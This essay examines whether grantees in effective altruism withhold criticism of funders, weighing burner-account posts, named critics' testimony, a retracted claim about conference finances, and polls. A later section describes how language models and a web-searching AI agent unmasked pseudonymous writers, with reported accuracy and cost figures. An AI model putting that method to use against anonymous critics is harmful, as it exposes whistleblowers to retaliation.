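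- People who depend on EA funders should criticize them less than equally well-informed people who don't.
- When people can criticize anonymously at little risk, they should raise serious problems that nobody has been willing to raise under their own name. If they mostly repeat what others have already signed, the loss is small.

None of these tests would be perfect, since people who leave may lose interest in the movement, and people who become critics may leave because of their criticisms. But the tests could produce evidence against the claim, and the authors proposed nothing similar.

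The contest provides a little evidence, though it is ambiguous. One judge, who identified as a leftist, thought ideological critiques were the kind most lacking among the entries, which is what a chilling effect would produce. But the judge was unsurprised that EA's most vocal online critics had not entered, since people who want the movement to disappear have little reason to improve it.

Halstead also thought it was circular for the group to hide its members' names and then cite this as proof that critics have to hide. He is right that the group's anonymity doesn't prove critics are in danger, though it is some evidence that its members were afraid. Halstead told the group that they would not face censure for presenting rational arguments, but they had already said that such verbal assurances were not enough.

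### Were the critiques weak, or just left-wing?

Several readers had a simpler explanation for why EAs reject deep critiques. One wrote that people should be open to good criticism without wasting time on bad criticism, and that the group did not distinguish between the two. To this reader, the group seemed to assume that EAs dismiss anti-capitalist and postcolonial arguments because they are closed-minded, when they might have considered the arguments and found them poor.

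The authors had partly anticipated this. They complained that EAs call critiques "poorly argued" or accuse critics of "bad epistemics" without giving reasons, when all they mean is that they disagree and dislike the author. This surely happens sometimes, but Halstead did give reasons, going through the post point by point and citing research against it. The authors then withdrew their claim that diversity along "essentially all dimensions" improves a group's thinking, and called it sloppy writing.

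The same reader suggested the post was really about "Doing EA Lefter", and asked whether EAs should be as open to anti-woke critics as to left-wing ones. Halstead thought the proposed reforms would turn EA into standard left-wing environmentalism. The authors replied that few of them identified with that label and that most of their claims had nothing to do with it. Halstead was unconvinced, and asked how many of them were right-wing. The post's examples of deep critiques do lean left, and its definition of a shallow critique includes not criticizing capitalism.

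The group's politics matter for interpreting how funders behave, though not for whether its members were afraid. A funder who thinks that wealth redistribution is a poor use of its money will turn down a proposal to work on it, whether or not the applicant has ever criticized anyone. It would be retaliation if the funder rejected a proposal it would otherwise have funded, on pandemic preparedness for example, because the applicant had criticized it. The group wanted funders to support more unorthodox work and to stop making critics afraid, and it treated these as parts of one problem, but a funder could do either without the other.

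The hostility was also less uniform than the theory suggests. The group's account has 413 points on the EA Forum, where established members' votes count for more, as the authors complained. One skeptical commenter suspected that people upvoted the group because being open to criticism looks virtuous. Even so, the score is hard to reconcile with the idea that EAs reflexively bury deep critiques, but it is little evidence of whether a grantmaker would have funded the authors if they had signed their names.

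### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Some of the clearest testimony in these discussions came from people who were not worried about funders. One commenter, who disliked the group's approach, had already written a left-wing critique of EA but was "definitely not releasing it in the current climate". The commenter thought that readers would lump it in with the ConcernedEAs posts and that people acting in bad faith would use it as a weapon.

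Halstead also feared speaking openly. He called criticizing diversity "career suicide" and expected to suffer personally just for discussing the counterarguments. The group thought this was an overstatement, and Halstead thought the group was exaggerating its own fears. Neither side offered a way to measure the risk.

Another critic had recently published a pseudonymous post about an emotional aspect of EA culture, and considered it a deep criticism because it could affect the status of prominent people. This critic said the group's explanation did not capture their own reason for hiding their name, and that decentralizing EA would not have led them to use their real name. Someone replied that the post was more a suggestion about community health than a criticism of EA, so this disagreement also depended on what counts as deep criticism.

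The critic suggested three possible reasons so many people were using pseudonyms. They might rightly fear retaliation, they might overestimate the risk of it, or EAs might take pseudonymous criticism unusually seriously, so that people with personal reasons for privacy could hide their names and still expect to be heard. The critic thought the answer was probably a combination, but did not know how anyone could tell how much each contributed.

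## A grantee's burner account and the argument over anonymity (2023)

Most of the group behind "Doing EA Better" depended on grants, but they described the fear of funders in general terms. A few weeks later, a single grantee described their own fear in much more detail in *Why People Use Burner Accounts*, posted on the EA Forum on February 8, 2023. The grantee claimed to work at an EA organization with significant funding from Open Philanthropy, and said they read the forum every week and still went to some of the movement's conferences.

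### Two years of silence

About two years earlier, the author had come to think that people in EA too often mixed funding with personal relationships, but "chose not to speak up for fear of being blacklisted". They had many more chances to write about it but lacked the courage each time, until other people's burner posts inspired them.

The author also had a question they still would not ask under their own name. They suspected that an inner circle of grantees, mostly in the San Francisco Bay Area, could get money just by asking for it, often after already spending it. The obvious way to find out was to email Open Philanthropy. The author liked to think that the funder kept no blacklist, but put the chance that it did at 1 to 20%. If it did, the author's organization might lose its funding, and the author their livelihood, for asking about someone else's grant.

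This is a clearer first-hand report than anything in the two earlier cases. The author says what they held back, for how long, which funder they feared and what they thought it might do.

The author's reasons for believing in blacklists were much weaker. They thought that some EA groups excluded people for trivial reasons and disguised this by calling those people "epistemically weak" or "not truth-seeking". But when commenters asked what a blacklist was, the author said they had never made one or seen anyone else's. They mentioned a friend whom Open Philanthropy had turned down for a scholarship for not being "truth-seeking enough". That feedback is vague, but it doesn't suggest a list. One commenter agreed that such phrases are often empty and work as "power moves", but wasn't convinced that the anecdotes were evidence of blacklists. Another understood blacklists to be for people who had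 committed assault or were a danger to others.

Nobody could check where the author worked. The author mentioned an earlier burner account from 2021 and said they would have reused it if they had saved the password. When a commenter asked for its name, the author looked up the old post but declined to identify it because their thinking had changed. They acknowledged that this undercut what they had said about reusing the account.

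### The claim that someone could check

The author's main example of favoritism was the Future Forum, a four-day conference in August 2022. Neighbors complained about the noise, and the organizers had to move to a new venue partway through. The author believed, from what volunteers had told them, that the move had put the conference into debt and that Open Philanthropy had bailed it out. They wrote that they couldn't verify this, but found it believable because they had seen well-connected people get smaller sums that way.

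The lead organizer, Isaak, replied that the conference had received three grants, and that the approval emails had arrived on February 28, July 5 and July 18, all before it opened on August 4. He had applied through the normal forms, usually one to three weeks before each approval. The budget already included money for emergencies, which covered the move. Leilani, whose organization had helped run the event, confirmed that funders had approved all the money in advance and that the conference had never been in debt. The author retracted the claim.

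Nobody posted the emails, but both organizers were identifiable, and Open Philanthropy could have contradicted them. Isaak also confirmed that the organizers lost their venue and that staff from the Centre for Effective Altruism had to step in, which the volunteers had seen for themselves. The mistake was about the money, which the volunteers were less likely to know about.

Even if the claim had been true, it would not have shown much favoritism. A commenter who seemed to speak as a funder encouraged any EA project that unexpectedly went over budget to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, for retroactive funding. They thought this was better than giving every project enough money in advance to cover almost any emergency.

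The retraction is a good reason to be skeptical of the author's other inferences about funders, including the suspicion that Open Philanthropy might keep a blacklist, so it makes it less likely that their fear was justified. But it doesn't make the fear less likely to have been sincere. People can be wrong about a conference's finances and still know why they didn't send an email, and someone who is quick to believe that funders play favorites will probably also be quick to fear them.

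The fear may also have contributed to the mistake. Someone too frightened to ask the funder a question has to rely on rumors, so their criticism will contain more errors. Readers who notice the errors may then dismiss the rest of the criticism.

Some of the other points did not depend on rumors. Open Philanthropy had not named the investigator in its entry for the Future Forum grant, and the author proposed that every entry should name both the investigator and the person who made the final decision. A commenter asked whether the funder had a public policy on conflicts of interest, and thought the question important enough to write a separate post about it. These are ordinary governance suggestions, and it would be a loss if grantees were too frightened to make them.

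### When silence pays

The author's reasoning can be written as a calculation. Let *p* be the chance that speaking up leads to a penalty, *L* the loss if it does, and *B* the speaker's private benefit from speaking. Silence pays when *pL* is greater than *B*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *B*/*L*. With a benefit worth $1,000 and a loss of $100,000, a 1% chance of a penalty is enough to cancel out the benefit. The threshold changes with the grantee's circumstances, as these invented examples show:

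| Situation | Benefit | Loss | Silence pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grantee who depends on one funder | $1,000 | $100,000 | 1% |
| Same grantee, with less to gain | $100 | $100,000 | 0.1% |
| Grantee whom another funder would support | $1,000 | $10,000 | 10% |

The author's 1 to 20% is the chance that a blacklist exists, so *p*, the chance of a penalty, is lower. To suffer a penalty, the author would also have to end up on the list, and their organization would have to lose its money as a result. Suppose an existing blacklist has a 50% chance of including the author, and being on it has a 20% chance of losing the organization its money. Then *p* is between 0.1% and 2%, and the expected loss is between $100 and $2,000. With a benefit of $1,000, the author should send the email if the true figure is near the bottom of that range and keep quiet if it is near the top.

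But $1,000 is probably too high. Someone who questions another organization's grant gains almost nothing personally, even if the answer is useful to everyone else. If the benefit is worth only $50, staying silent is the better choice across the whole range. The estimated loss may be too low, since the author's colleagues would lose their jobs too.

Grantees can therefore sincerely fear retaliation even if it is rare. If the true chance of a penalty were 1% and a hundred grantees in this position spoke up, on average only one would be punished. If the calculation persuaded all hundred to keep quiet, nobody would be punished and the funder would never hear from any of them.

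A commenter made a similar argument in words under *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* (2023), the post by the forum user Quinn that had prompted the grantee's own. Another commenter thought the benefit of signing a controversial post was much larger. She argued that people in EA gain status by criticizing openly, being brave and admitting mistakes, and that anyone the movement punished would at least learn that they should leave. Someone replied that she had left out the possibility that powerful people would "torpedo" the critic. She thought this risk was small compared with the likely benefits.

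Both sides of the argument over anonymity may be right, but about different people. One commenter had benefited a lot from saying controversial things under their own name, but another pointed out that this person was close to EA's leaders and usually defended their views. Under the grantee's post, a junior person in AI safety said that speaking their mind had never hurt them but had hurt others they knew. They suggested that the difference might be because their ethical views were close to those of senior people, they were not a leftist, they chose their words very carefully, and they had achievements that nobody could ignore. They also tended to share their vaguer criticisms only with people they trusted.

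The risk of criticizing a funder also depends on the subject. One participant called leaders' assurances cheap talk, which a commenter thought unfair because GiveWell had given him tens of thousands of dollars for criticizing its work. Another commenter replied that his criticism of GiveWell was technical, whereas pointing out a conflict of interest is "office politics" and carries more social risk. The grantee's question about how Open Philanthropy chose its grantees was of the riskier kind.

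Some commenters objected to this way of thinking altogether. One told the grantee that if they believed their funder was corrupt, they had a duty to become a "troublemaker" or give up the money. She said she had turned down lucrative offers herself, including one from an EA fund, because they seemed corrupt. It is reasonable to ask this of altruists, since the calculation above counts only the effects on the speaker. But people who need the money are probably more likely to follow the selfish calculation.

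### Why were there so many burner accounts?

Quinn thought the burner accounts were a sign that the community was failing at something, and that if the people using them were responding rationally to their environment, someone should fix that environment. But Quinn also thought some of the anonymous comments were cowardly. One participant found ten anonymous accounts, including ConcernedEAs, in about five minutes of skimming a few days of posts and comments.

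A commenter suggested that the anonymity might be the result of an information cascade. In this explanation, a few people claim that critics suffer for speaking publicly, so others post their criticisms anonymously. Readers then take the anonymous posts as evidence that speaking publicly is dangerous, and even more people post anonymously. The commenter believed that retaliation had probably happened at some point but would have been very surprised if it was widespread, especially because many of the anonymous criticisms were so mild.

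If this is right, ten burner accounts might contain no more information about funders than the first two did. But one would also expect a burst of anonymous posts if something had gone wrong and many people had noticed it independently. FTX had just collapsed, and journalists were paying close attention to the movement.

The cascade hypothesis could explain why the grantee spoke when they did, but not why they had been afraid to. Other burner posts encouraged them to write, but if their dates are right, their silence began in about early 2021, before "Democratising Risk" came out and long before this wave of accounts.

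Another commenter suspected that people exaggerate their fear of professional retaliation because it is the most respectable excuse for anonymity, earning more sympathy than a fear of being looked at funny, which seems cowardly. This is plausible, and it should lower confidence in any stated reason for hiding. It applies less well to the grantee, who repeatedly admitted that they had lacked courage and who had little reputation to protect on a burner account.

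The same commenter thought EA institutions did retaliate against people who stepped out of line, about as much as other white-collar employers do. In the cases they knew of, the causes were things like supporting a disfavored institution or losing a bureaucratic power struggle, not forum posts. The account is second-hand and gives no names, but it is notable because the commenter thought the public fears were overstated.

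Several users were hiding their identity from people outside EA rather than from funders. One had switched to a burner account after a public controversy about Nick Bostrom. They were happy to say the same things at their local EA group, but worried about journalists looking for someone to call a eugenicist and about what a search for their name would show. Another had a job outside EA where reputation mattered, and regularly opened new accounts so that nobody could piece together who they were. The number of burner accounts is therefore a poor measure of how many people are afraid of funders.

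### Examples for and against

The commenter who proposed the cascade hypothesis also asked for examples of people who had suffered for criticizing in public. Others in the thread offered a few pieces of evidence, none of it conclusive.

A staff member at Rethink Priorities, an EA research organization, said it completely ignored applicants' forum history when hiring. Some of the forum's highest-scoring users worked there. When another user found this hard to believe, staff explained that hiring depended mainly on test tasks. They said a good post might lead to an invitation to apply, but a badly received one would not count against anybody. This is useful evidence about only one employer, and a grantee's fear is about funders. Funders have no standard test that would let them ignore what they already know about an applicant.

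One commenter cited PELTIV, an abandoned proposal at the Centre for Effective Altruism to score conference attendees, as a reason for fear. According to an article quoted in the thread, people working on global poverty or climate change got low scores, while people working on AI or at EA organizations got the highest. The commenter thought it was reasonable to worry that an organization that had considered tracking people at conferences might also track what they wrote online. Others replied that the scores seemed to depend on which problem someone worked on, and that anyone who takes the time to criticize an organization probably shares its goals. The proposal was never put into practice, and although it makes the fear easier to understand, it does not show that anyone scored people for criticizing funders.

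The closest thing to a report of retaliation came from an anonymous user, who said that an influential senior EA had explicitly denied support for their project because of their opinions. The senior person had not said which opinions. The user inferred that the objection was to their public criticism of senior EAs and organizations, because nobody had ever objected to any of their other views. It is unclear whether "support" meant money or whether the senior person was a funder.

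One commenter offered to run an experiment in which they would write a real grant proposal, ask grantmakers how much money it deserved, publish a harsh attack on the same funders, and then submit the proposal. A grant smaller than the estimate would suggest that criticizing funders leads to less funding. Someone pointed out that announcing the plan on the forum had ruined it, because the funders would know they were being tested. The commenter joked that they should have used a burner account. A single proposal would not have shown much, since grants differ from estimates for many reasons, but a series of matched proposals would be better evidence than anything else in the thread.

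### Language models and future testimony

One participant in Quinn's thread warned that AI might become much better within a decade at stylometry, identifying authors by their writing style. Just eight months after the grantee's post, the blogger Jeff Kaufman, writing as jefftk (2023), reported in *Linking Alt Accounts* that he had run a simple stylometry program on LessWrong and the EA Forum. After training on half of the data, it consistently linked accounts in the other half. It also identified at least one secret second account that he already knew about.

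By 2026, identifying anonymous writers from their prose no longer required special software. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the most likely writer of a 125-word passage, though two other chatbots guessed wrong. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026), jefftk found that three chatbots could identify him from single paragraphs he had never published, including an email about ventilation at a dance, but not from his 2003 college application drafts. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, got the same result as Piper despite considering himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet.

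These anecdotes come from people with a lot of writing online, but larger studies are consistent with them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the identifying details and gave summaries of the users' posts to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their LinkedIn profiles are easier to find than most pseudonymous users, and the agent had their whole posting history, which a burner account does not provide.

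A single text may be enough to identify an anonymous writer, though. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested models on 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. With no web access and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time. An AI safety researcher who publishes papers under their own name and criticizes a funder anonymously is in an uncomfortably similar position.

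The method is limited mainly by how much of someone's writing the model has seen. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 identified fewer than 2% of texts by people it reported no knowledge of. An operations assistant who has never published anything is still fairly safe, but well-known researchers and prolific forum users, who often know the most about funders, are not. Anonymous testimony may therefore come increasingly from people with less to report.

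An anonymous critic faces a penalty only if someone identifies them and the funder then punishes them. Suppose the chance of punishment after identification is 10% and the loss is $100,000. If the chance of identification is 1%, the expected loss is $100. If it is 55%, the expected loss is $5,500. Many people who would accept the first risk would refuse the second, even if funders had not become more vindictive. So a drop in burner posts after 2026 would not show that people have become less afraid.

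Colleagues also have information that the models in the second study lacked. The grantee mentioned their funder, the type of organization they worked for and the events they attended, so someone at Open Philanthropy could have started with a fairly short list. Lermen and colleagues found that matching accounts to people was easier with fewer candidates. Matches can also be wrong. On public texts, Fable 5.2 was wrong 13% of the time when it was at least 25% confident, and in a small field the wrong name might belong to another grantee. Anyone, not only a funder, can paste an old post into a chatbot. That includes posts from 2023, whose writers chose what to reveal before these models existed.

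Kaufman recommends asking a language model to rewrite anonymous posts in someone else's style. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting helps only partially, because the content can still identify the writer. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous would also have to remove identifying details, but readers would need those details to check the story. The grantee already faced this problem in 2023, when they said they had more than 20 anecdotes about people misusing the language of rationality but did not publish them, partly because the details might reveal the grantee's identity.

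Two people in Quinn's thread suggested a partial solution in which a trusted third party would confirm facts such as an anonymous author's employer or conference attendance without revealing their name. One commenter volunteered to do it. If the third party also wrote up the testimony in their own words, readers could not identify the author by their writing style. The author would still have to find someone in a small field whom they trusted and who did not depend on the same funder.

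## Named people who say that they or others hold back

About two weeks after the grantee's burner post, Ozzie Gooen described a similar fear under his own name. Gooen led the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that was trying to improve how people evaluate longtermist projects. He had done some grantmaking himself and knew many of the movement's funders personally, but he wrote that "they still make me very nervous" in "Who is Uncomfortable Critiquing Who, Around EA?", which he posted on the EA Forum on February 24, 2023.

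Gooen respected most of the funders and mainly blamed the situation. EA had only a few funders, their opinions seemed highly correlated, and he thought this might last another 20 to 50 years. He wrote that to people who don't understand these funders very well, upsetting one can feel like a "lifetime ban" from almost every senior position in the movement.

Gooen described his own nervousness, but he did not say that he had withheld criticism of any funder. The only criticism he said he kept to himself was of a former boss, because he didn't want to be fired.

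He also claimed that the people who could give the best critiques "generally stay quiet". In his view, loud critics are more often people with little to lose, who also tend to know less. He based this on conversations, introspection and his experience as an employee and manager, and he asked for better research. One early reviewer told him that discomfort wasn't a problem at all.

Gooen probably knew more insiders than most people who have written about this. But a well-connected researcher can take an objection directly to a program officer, which leaves no public record, and people who have spent years around a funder may agree with it more than outsiders do. A forum user who collected criticisms by walking around an EA conference in San Francisco also suggested that people don't write them up because they are busy, lazy, unsure the problem is real, or unwilling to be responsible for a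 criticism that turns out to be wrong.

### Gooen's map of who is uncomfortable

Most of the essay is about groups other than grantees and funders. Gooen thought that nearly everyone was at least a little afraid of everyone else:

| Critic | Target | How Gooen saw it |
|---|---|---|
| EA evaluators | Global poverty charities | Fair game, though evaluators mostly cover the best charities |
| Longtermists | Longtermist organizations | Little public evaluation, because evaluators and staff are social peers |
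| EA community members | Funders and leaders | People seem particularly nervous |
| Funders and leaders | Grantees and community members | Very little public criticism |
| EAs | Neighboring groups | Often dismissive without saying why, partly for fear of a backlash |
| Neighboring groups | EA | Plenty of loud criticism, but some well-informed people hold back |

He made a partial exception for AI safety, where he saw many candid discussions of strategies and research directions. It is easier to say that a research agenda won't work than that the organization pursuing it is badly run.

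If Gooen is right about longtermist organizations, more funders would solve only part of the problem. A researcher with five possible funders may still not want to publish a harsh review of an organization whose staff she regularly sees at conferences.

A commenter complained that AI safety researchers often ignore well-written criticism, citing a series of LessWrong posts on deceptive AI that had received one or two thoughtful replies at best. Gooen agreed that there were bottlenecks besides fear and added a note to the essay. He wrote that critics often waste their time because they misunderstand how decision-makers think.

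### Why funders keep quiet too

Gooen thought criticizing people you have power over could be even more awkward than criticizing people who have power over you. A funder who attacks a grantee in public looks like a bully, and funders are heavily outnumbered by the people who might argue back. He had very rarely seen EA funders say anything bad about an organization in public. Usually they signaled disapproval only by not funding it. He named the Long-Term Future Fund, which publishes write-ups of the projects it supports, as an exception.

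One commenter rejected this explanation, arguing that managers don't criticize employees in public because they can fire them instead, so their silence isn't evidence of whether they feel awkward. Gooen replied that middle managers often can't fire people easily. The commenter answered that criticizing them publicly would still achieve nothing. The objection is even stronger for grantmakers, since declining a proposal is easier than firing someone. It is weaker when a former employee or rejected applicant attacks an organization online, because then the organization has something to gain by replying.

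Applicants often don't learn what a funder thinks of them. In a companion essay on the difficulties of criticism, Gooen wrote that people who sense dislike but don't know the reason tend to invent one, and that these guesses are often especially bad. He had heard people say that funders disliked them because they had criticized the funders or didn't go to the right parties. When a funder gives no reasons, people can come to tell stories of retaliation that never happened, but real retaliation would also be harder to detect. Gooen called the combination of public reticence and private power "catastrophic for trust building".

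In another forum discussion about Open Philanthropy, someone who seemed to speak from the funder's side complained that EAs respond to every concession with a fight, and concluded, "I'll choose to be less legible instead". This slightly supports Gooen's view that funders hold back because of how the community reacts.

Gooen kept discussing Open Philanthropy in public. In March 2025, in a thread under *Ozzie Gooen's Quick takes*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy and the EA community had unspoken expectations of each other and should make them clearer. He added that he was not disagreeing with Open Philanthropy's position.

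### Why people who feel safe may be wrong about others

One of the longest replies to Gooen's essay appears to be by Michael Plant, a philosopher with an Oxford doctorate who directed the Happier Lives Institute, a charity evaluator that measures success by people's happiness. The commenter described himself as a 6-foot-5 man with a philosophy PhD, still on British time at an EA conference, and said he had criticized the movement quite a bit. He expected people to assume he enjoyed criticizing it, but said he found it stressful and often unpleasant, and did it because he thought the issues were too important to ignore.

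Plant wrote that he spoke to many people who did not find longtermism particularly plausible but had decided it wasn't smart to say so. He thought this was rational because a skeptic had little to gain from objecting and potentially a lot to lose. He also thought that criticism of longtermist work was more personal, because it often means questioning the people running a project, while critics of a global health program can argue about the evidence.

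The report about skeptics is second-hand and gives no numbers. But if it is accurate, these people were clearly censoring themselves.

He also explained how powerful people could miss this. Some people had told him that everyone in EA felt free to criticize, and he suspected they were generalizing from themselves. Someone who controls funding mostly works with people who share their outlook, and those colleagues may feel safe enough to push back while people with more important disagreements say nothing.

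Suppose a funder has 100 grantees, of whom 70 share its basic outlook and 30 think its whole strategy is mistaken. Twenty of the 70 raise objections, mostly about details, but only one of the 30 does. From these 21 objections, the funder might naturally conclude that grantees speak freely and that almost none of them disagree deeply, even though 30 do.

These numbers are invented, and a funder whose grantees really agreed with it would hear much the same thing. Receiving a lot of criticism is therefore poor evidence that people feel free to disagree. People can also overestimate how many others are afraid to disagree, since frightened people tend to talk to each other.

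### Plant's experience as a critic

Plant himself criticized funders openly. In another comment he called it a "conflict of interest nightmare" that all the board members of Effective Ventures in the US, then the parent organization of the Centre for Effective Altruism, were current or former Open Philanthropy staff. Elsewhere he wrote that it was very hard to get funding for a project without the support of senior EAs, and that he spoke from experience.

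Funders may also withhold support because they disagree with the work. Plant had complained that staff at GiveWell ignored his work on happiness. A funder whom he addressed as Luke replied that he had followed the debate for years and disagreed on the substance. Plant answered that the GiveWell staff he had dealt with did not know the literature well. An applicant who gets no money can't easily tell whether a funder ignored an argument or considered it and found it unconvincing, and outside readers have even less information.

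In July 2023, the Happier Lives Institute appealed on the EA Forum for at least $205,000 to cover the next year's costs. Commenters attacked its research at length, and Plant wrote that the thread had taken a great deal of his time and badly affected his mental health. He thought his institute faced more public scrutiny than other evaluators, partly because it was challenging the conclusions of GiveWell, which was well loved.

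But his critics had found mistakes. The institute had claimed that therapy for depression was nine times as cost-effective as giving people cash, and correcting a data-coding error reduced this to 7.5 times. Plant admitted the error and apologized for being overconfident in an earlier fundraising post. His case shows that a critic can struggle to tell hostility from fair criticism of their own work, even when the exchange is public.

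### A critic who felt welcome

The philosopher David Thorstad had a much happier experience. He had started a blog called Ineffective Altruism two months before Gooen's essay and announced it on the forum in *New blog* (2022). He commented on the essay that he was continually surprised by how receptive EAs were to his criticisms. He said they regularly invited him to speak at conferences because of the blog and often read his posts in full, if anything preferring the dense ones. He found them more open to critics than many other communities he belonged to, including highly educated ones.

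Thorstad qualified this by saying that he had sometimes been frightened, had to change how he spoke to make sure people listened, and couldn't promise that nobody would ever penalize him. He also didn't want to speak for people who made other kinds of criticism or were in a different position.

Thorstad's own position was in some ways unusually secure. He wrote in *Blog update* (2023) that he was a research fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute that May and was due to become an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University in the fall. Open Philanthropy had funded the Oxford institute, so he was not yet independent of EA money when he wrote his comment, but he was about to be. When he later sought $1,000 on Manifund for two years of the blog's running costs, he said in *Reflective Altruism* that he would take no salary from it and that the Templeton Foundation paid for his unrelated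 research. By then, an offended EA funder could have withheld little more than the blog's running costs.

Gooen was probably more exposed financially, because his institute evaluates longtermist projects and has few likely funders outside the movement. Plant's institute needed donations to survive the year and was asking for them on the same forum where he criticized other organizations. Thorstad had the best alternative and was the most relaxed of the three, as one would expect if money influences self-censorship. But three people are too few to show a pattern, and Thorstad may also have been relaxed because he wrote in the academic style that EAs tend to like.

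Thorstad's testimony is good evidence that many EAs will read a serious critic and invite him to their events. He was still posting on the forum in December 2024, when his *Blog update* (2024) got 98 points. His testimony is weaker evidence about grantmakers. It also doesn't contradict Plant's report about skeptics who never said anything, since Thorstad's readers could only respond to what he published.

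### Should people speak up anyway?

In January 2023, a month before Gooen's essay, LessWrong staff member RobertM published *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles* (RobertM, 2023). He wrote that since moving to Berkeley he kept hearing that people were reluctant to voice disagreements, and that it surprised him each time. He said many worried about annoying an important funder by criticizing ideas it supported or questioning its honesty, and he tried to persuade people to stop acting on such fears.

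These reports are second-hand, but they come from someone who thought people exaggerated the danger and wished they would ignore it. He had no obvious reason to overstate how common the fear was in his circles, which makes his reports somewhat more credible.

RobertM listed eight possible outcomes, depending on whether someone publishes a criticism, whether it is accurate, and whether the funder pays for their work. He thought people feared the two in which they publish and get no money. But people who say nothing also get rejected, so the risk of speaking is only the increase in the chance of rejection. RobertM believed people overestimated this risk and underestimated the harm of staying silent.

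He then argued that critics should publish their criticism even if it would lose them funding. His reason was that if a funder refuses to support someone because of an accurate criticism, other people can react only if they see both the criticism and the refusal. He allowed that a refusal might be fair if the criticism is wrong in a way that reveals very poor judgment, but he thought most good-faith critics who worried about this had impostor syndrome.

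This addresses the difficulty of documenting retaliation, but it requires one person to risk their income so that everyone else can learn something. RobertM recognized this and wanted the community to support people who suffered for well-founded criticism, perhaps with prizes for critics whom others had initially ignored, but he wasn't sure how this would work. He also acknowledged that it was easier for him to be brave because he could return to software engineering if he angered every funder and employer in the field, and he knew that many others had no such option.

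One reply came from a commenter whose criticism of longtermism had become a reading in the EA Handbook. They used to think that people who feared losing jobs and grants had social anxiety. Then a prominent longtermist organization rejected their job application straight away because they weren't convinced of longtermism. The commenter concluded that those fears were more justified than they had thought.

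The organization told the commenter why it had rejected them, and the reason was not retaliation. An organization may reasonably want staff who believe in its mission, and the commenter thought the rejection was perfectly fine. Still, the case shows that a grantee who hides doubts about longtermism may be right that they would lose opportunities by admitting them, even if no funder ever punishes anyone for criticism.

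### A bet that missed the point

In *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism Is Much Worse than Commonly Recognized*, Evan Gaensbauer (2022) wrote that fear was the "single barrier" left to his writing a series of articles. Linch, a forum user, suggested that he write them anyway and offered to bet $10 that each article would have a score of at least zero after a week, unless its arguments were bad.

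This reply was more concrete than the usual reassurance, but zero is a low threshold for a forum score, and a grantee can get plenty of upvotes and still lose a grant. A bet on whether Gaensbauer would be refused money or a job would have been more relevant, though much harder to settle.

Another commenter said they had never encountered the fear that Gaensbauer described, and asked anyone who had encountered it to send details privately. The commenter also pointed out that calling criticism "hard" could mean that organizations rarely change their policies in response or, much worse, that they take away critics' professional opportunities.

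Almost a year later, Gaensbauer wrote in the same thread that someone else's post about steering the EA movement had said most of what he'd wanted to say, and said it better. If so, readers may have missed less through his silence than he feared. Other people sometimes notice the same problem and write about it, but this is harder when only one grantee has seen the evidence.

### When grantees adopt the funder's view

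A funder can also influence people without making anyone hide an opinion. Abraham Rowe, who had worked in animal advocacy and at charities inside and outside EA, posted a draft in March 2025 about how readily EAs deferred to funders. He had written most of it in November 2023 and warned readers that it was extremely low-confidence.

Rowe described an organization that made a major change to its strategy after at most three sentences of feedback from a funder, without talking to anyone first. Two leaders of EA organizations separately told him that they didn't fully understand an argument but had moved heavily toward it because a funder believed it. He also saw people carry out projects that everyone involved except the funder thought were a bad idea. He left out names to protect confidentiality, so outsiders can't check these stories.

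The people who carried out projects they thought were bad were complying with a funder, and may or may not have told the funder so. The two leaders, by contrast, had changed their minds, so they no longer had a dissenting view to withhold.

Commenters disagreed about why organizations deferred to Open Philanthropy. One suspected that its power mattered more than their respect for it. Another replied that changing your actions to please a funder is different from changing your beliefs, but can lead to it. People don't like to think they are doing something only for money, so they may come to believe that the funder's priorities are right. The commenter added that if they then also defer to the funder as an expert, they count its opinion twice. A survey of self-censorship would miss people whose beliefs had changed in this way, and it would also miss donors choosing people who already agree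 with them.

Rowe thought funders were badly informed partly because organizations depended on them so heavily. An organization that handled one conversation with Open Philanthropy badly could lose its funding and all its jobs, so it had a strong reason to present its work favorably. Groups also avoided criticizing each other to funders, for fear of seeming to undermine a competitor. His most serious example is second-hand. He understood that staff at many animal welfare organizations knew about pervasive sexual harassment by certain individuals, but that major funders did not hear about it for several years. He thought bad news about individuals failed to reach funders for much the same reasons as bad news about projects.

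A commenter who heads a nonprofit that gets only a minority of its money from EA sources found Rowe's stories "a bit bizarre". In the commenter's seven years running it, no funder had asked for a major change of direction, and the commenter could hardly imagine deferring to people who knew less about the work than the staff did. But the commenter added that large charities outside EA often "chase the money", starting programs they have little expertise in because a donor will pay for them. So dependence on funders also distorts charities outside EA, though perhaps it affects their programs more than their beliefs.

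A grantmaker who managed a modest animal welfare portfolio supported part of Rowe's account. A grantee had told them the week before that a program wasn't working out as planned, and the grantmaker found this refreshing "because it is so rare".

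## Surveys and polls on holding back

The individual accounts quoted so far can't show what share of grantees hold back. Several forum users, researchers and funders have run surveys that touch on the question, but none of those described here asked grantees whether they had withheld criticism of a funder. The polls about fear were open to anyone and mostly concerned other subjects, while the surveys with better samples were about trust or satisfaction.

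### Polls that anyone could answer

Gooen thought organizations should survey people about how comfortable they felt giving feedback, instead of asking themselves whether they were open to it. As an example, he ran some Twitter polls for his February 2023 essay. He called them "incredibly hasty" and "obviously very biased", mainly because they reached only his audience there. People who follow the head of an evaluation nonprofit probably think about criticism more than most, and many may never have held a grant. Gooen wrote that the people to ask were those with "the most to lose, or the least to gain".

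Another forum user set up an anonymous form asking which opinions people would be reluctant to express in front of other effective altruists, and published the answers. One commenter said about 100 people responded. Some doubted utilitarianism or polyamory, some thought abortion was wrong, and others criticized particular EA organizations. The count therefore doesn't distinguish a grantee who feared for a grant from someone who feared their friends' reaction to their views on abortion.

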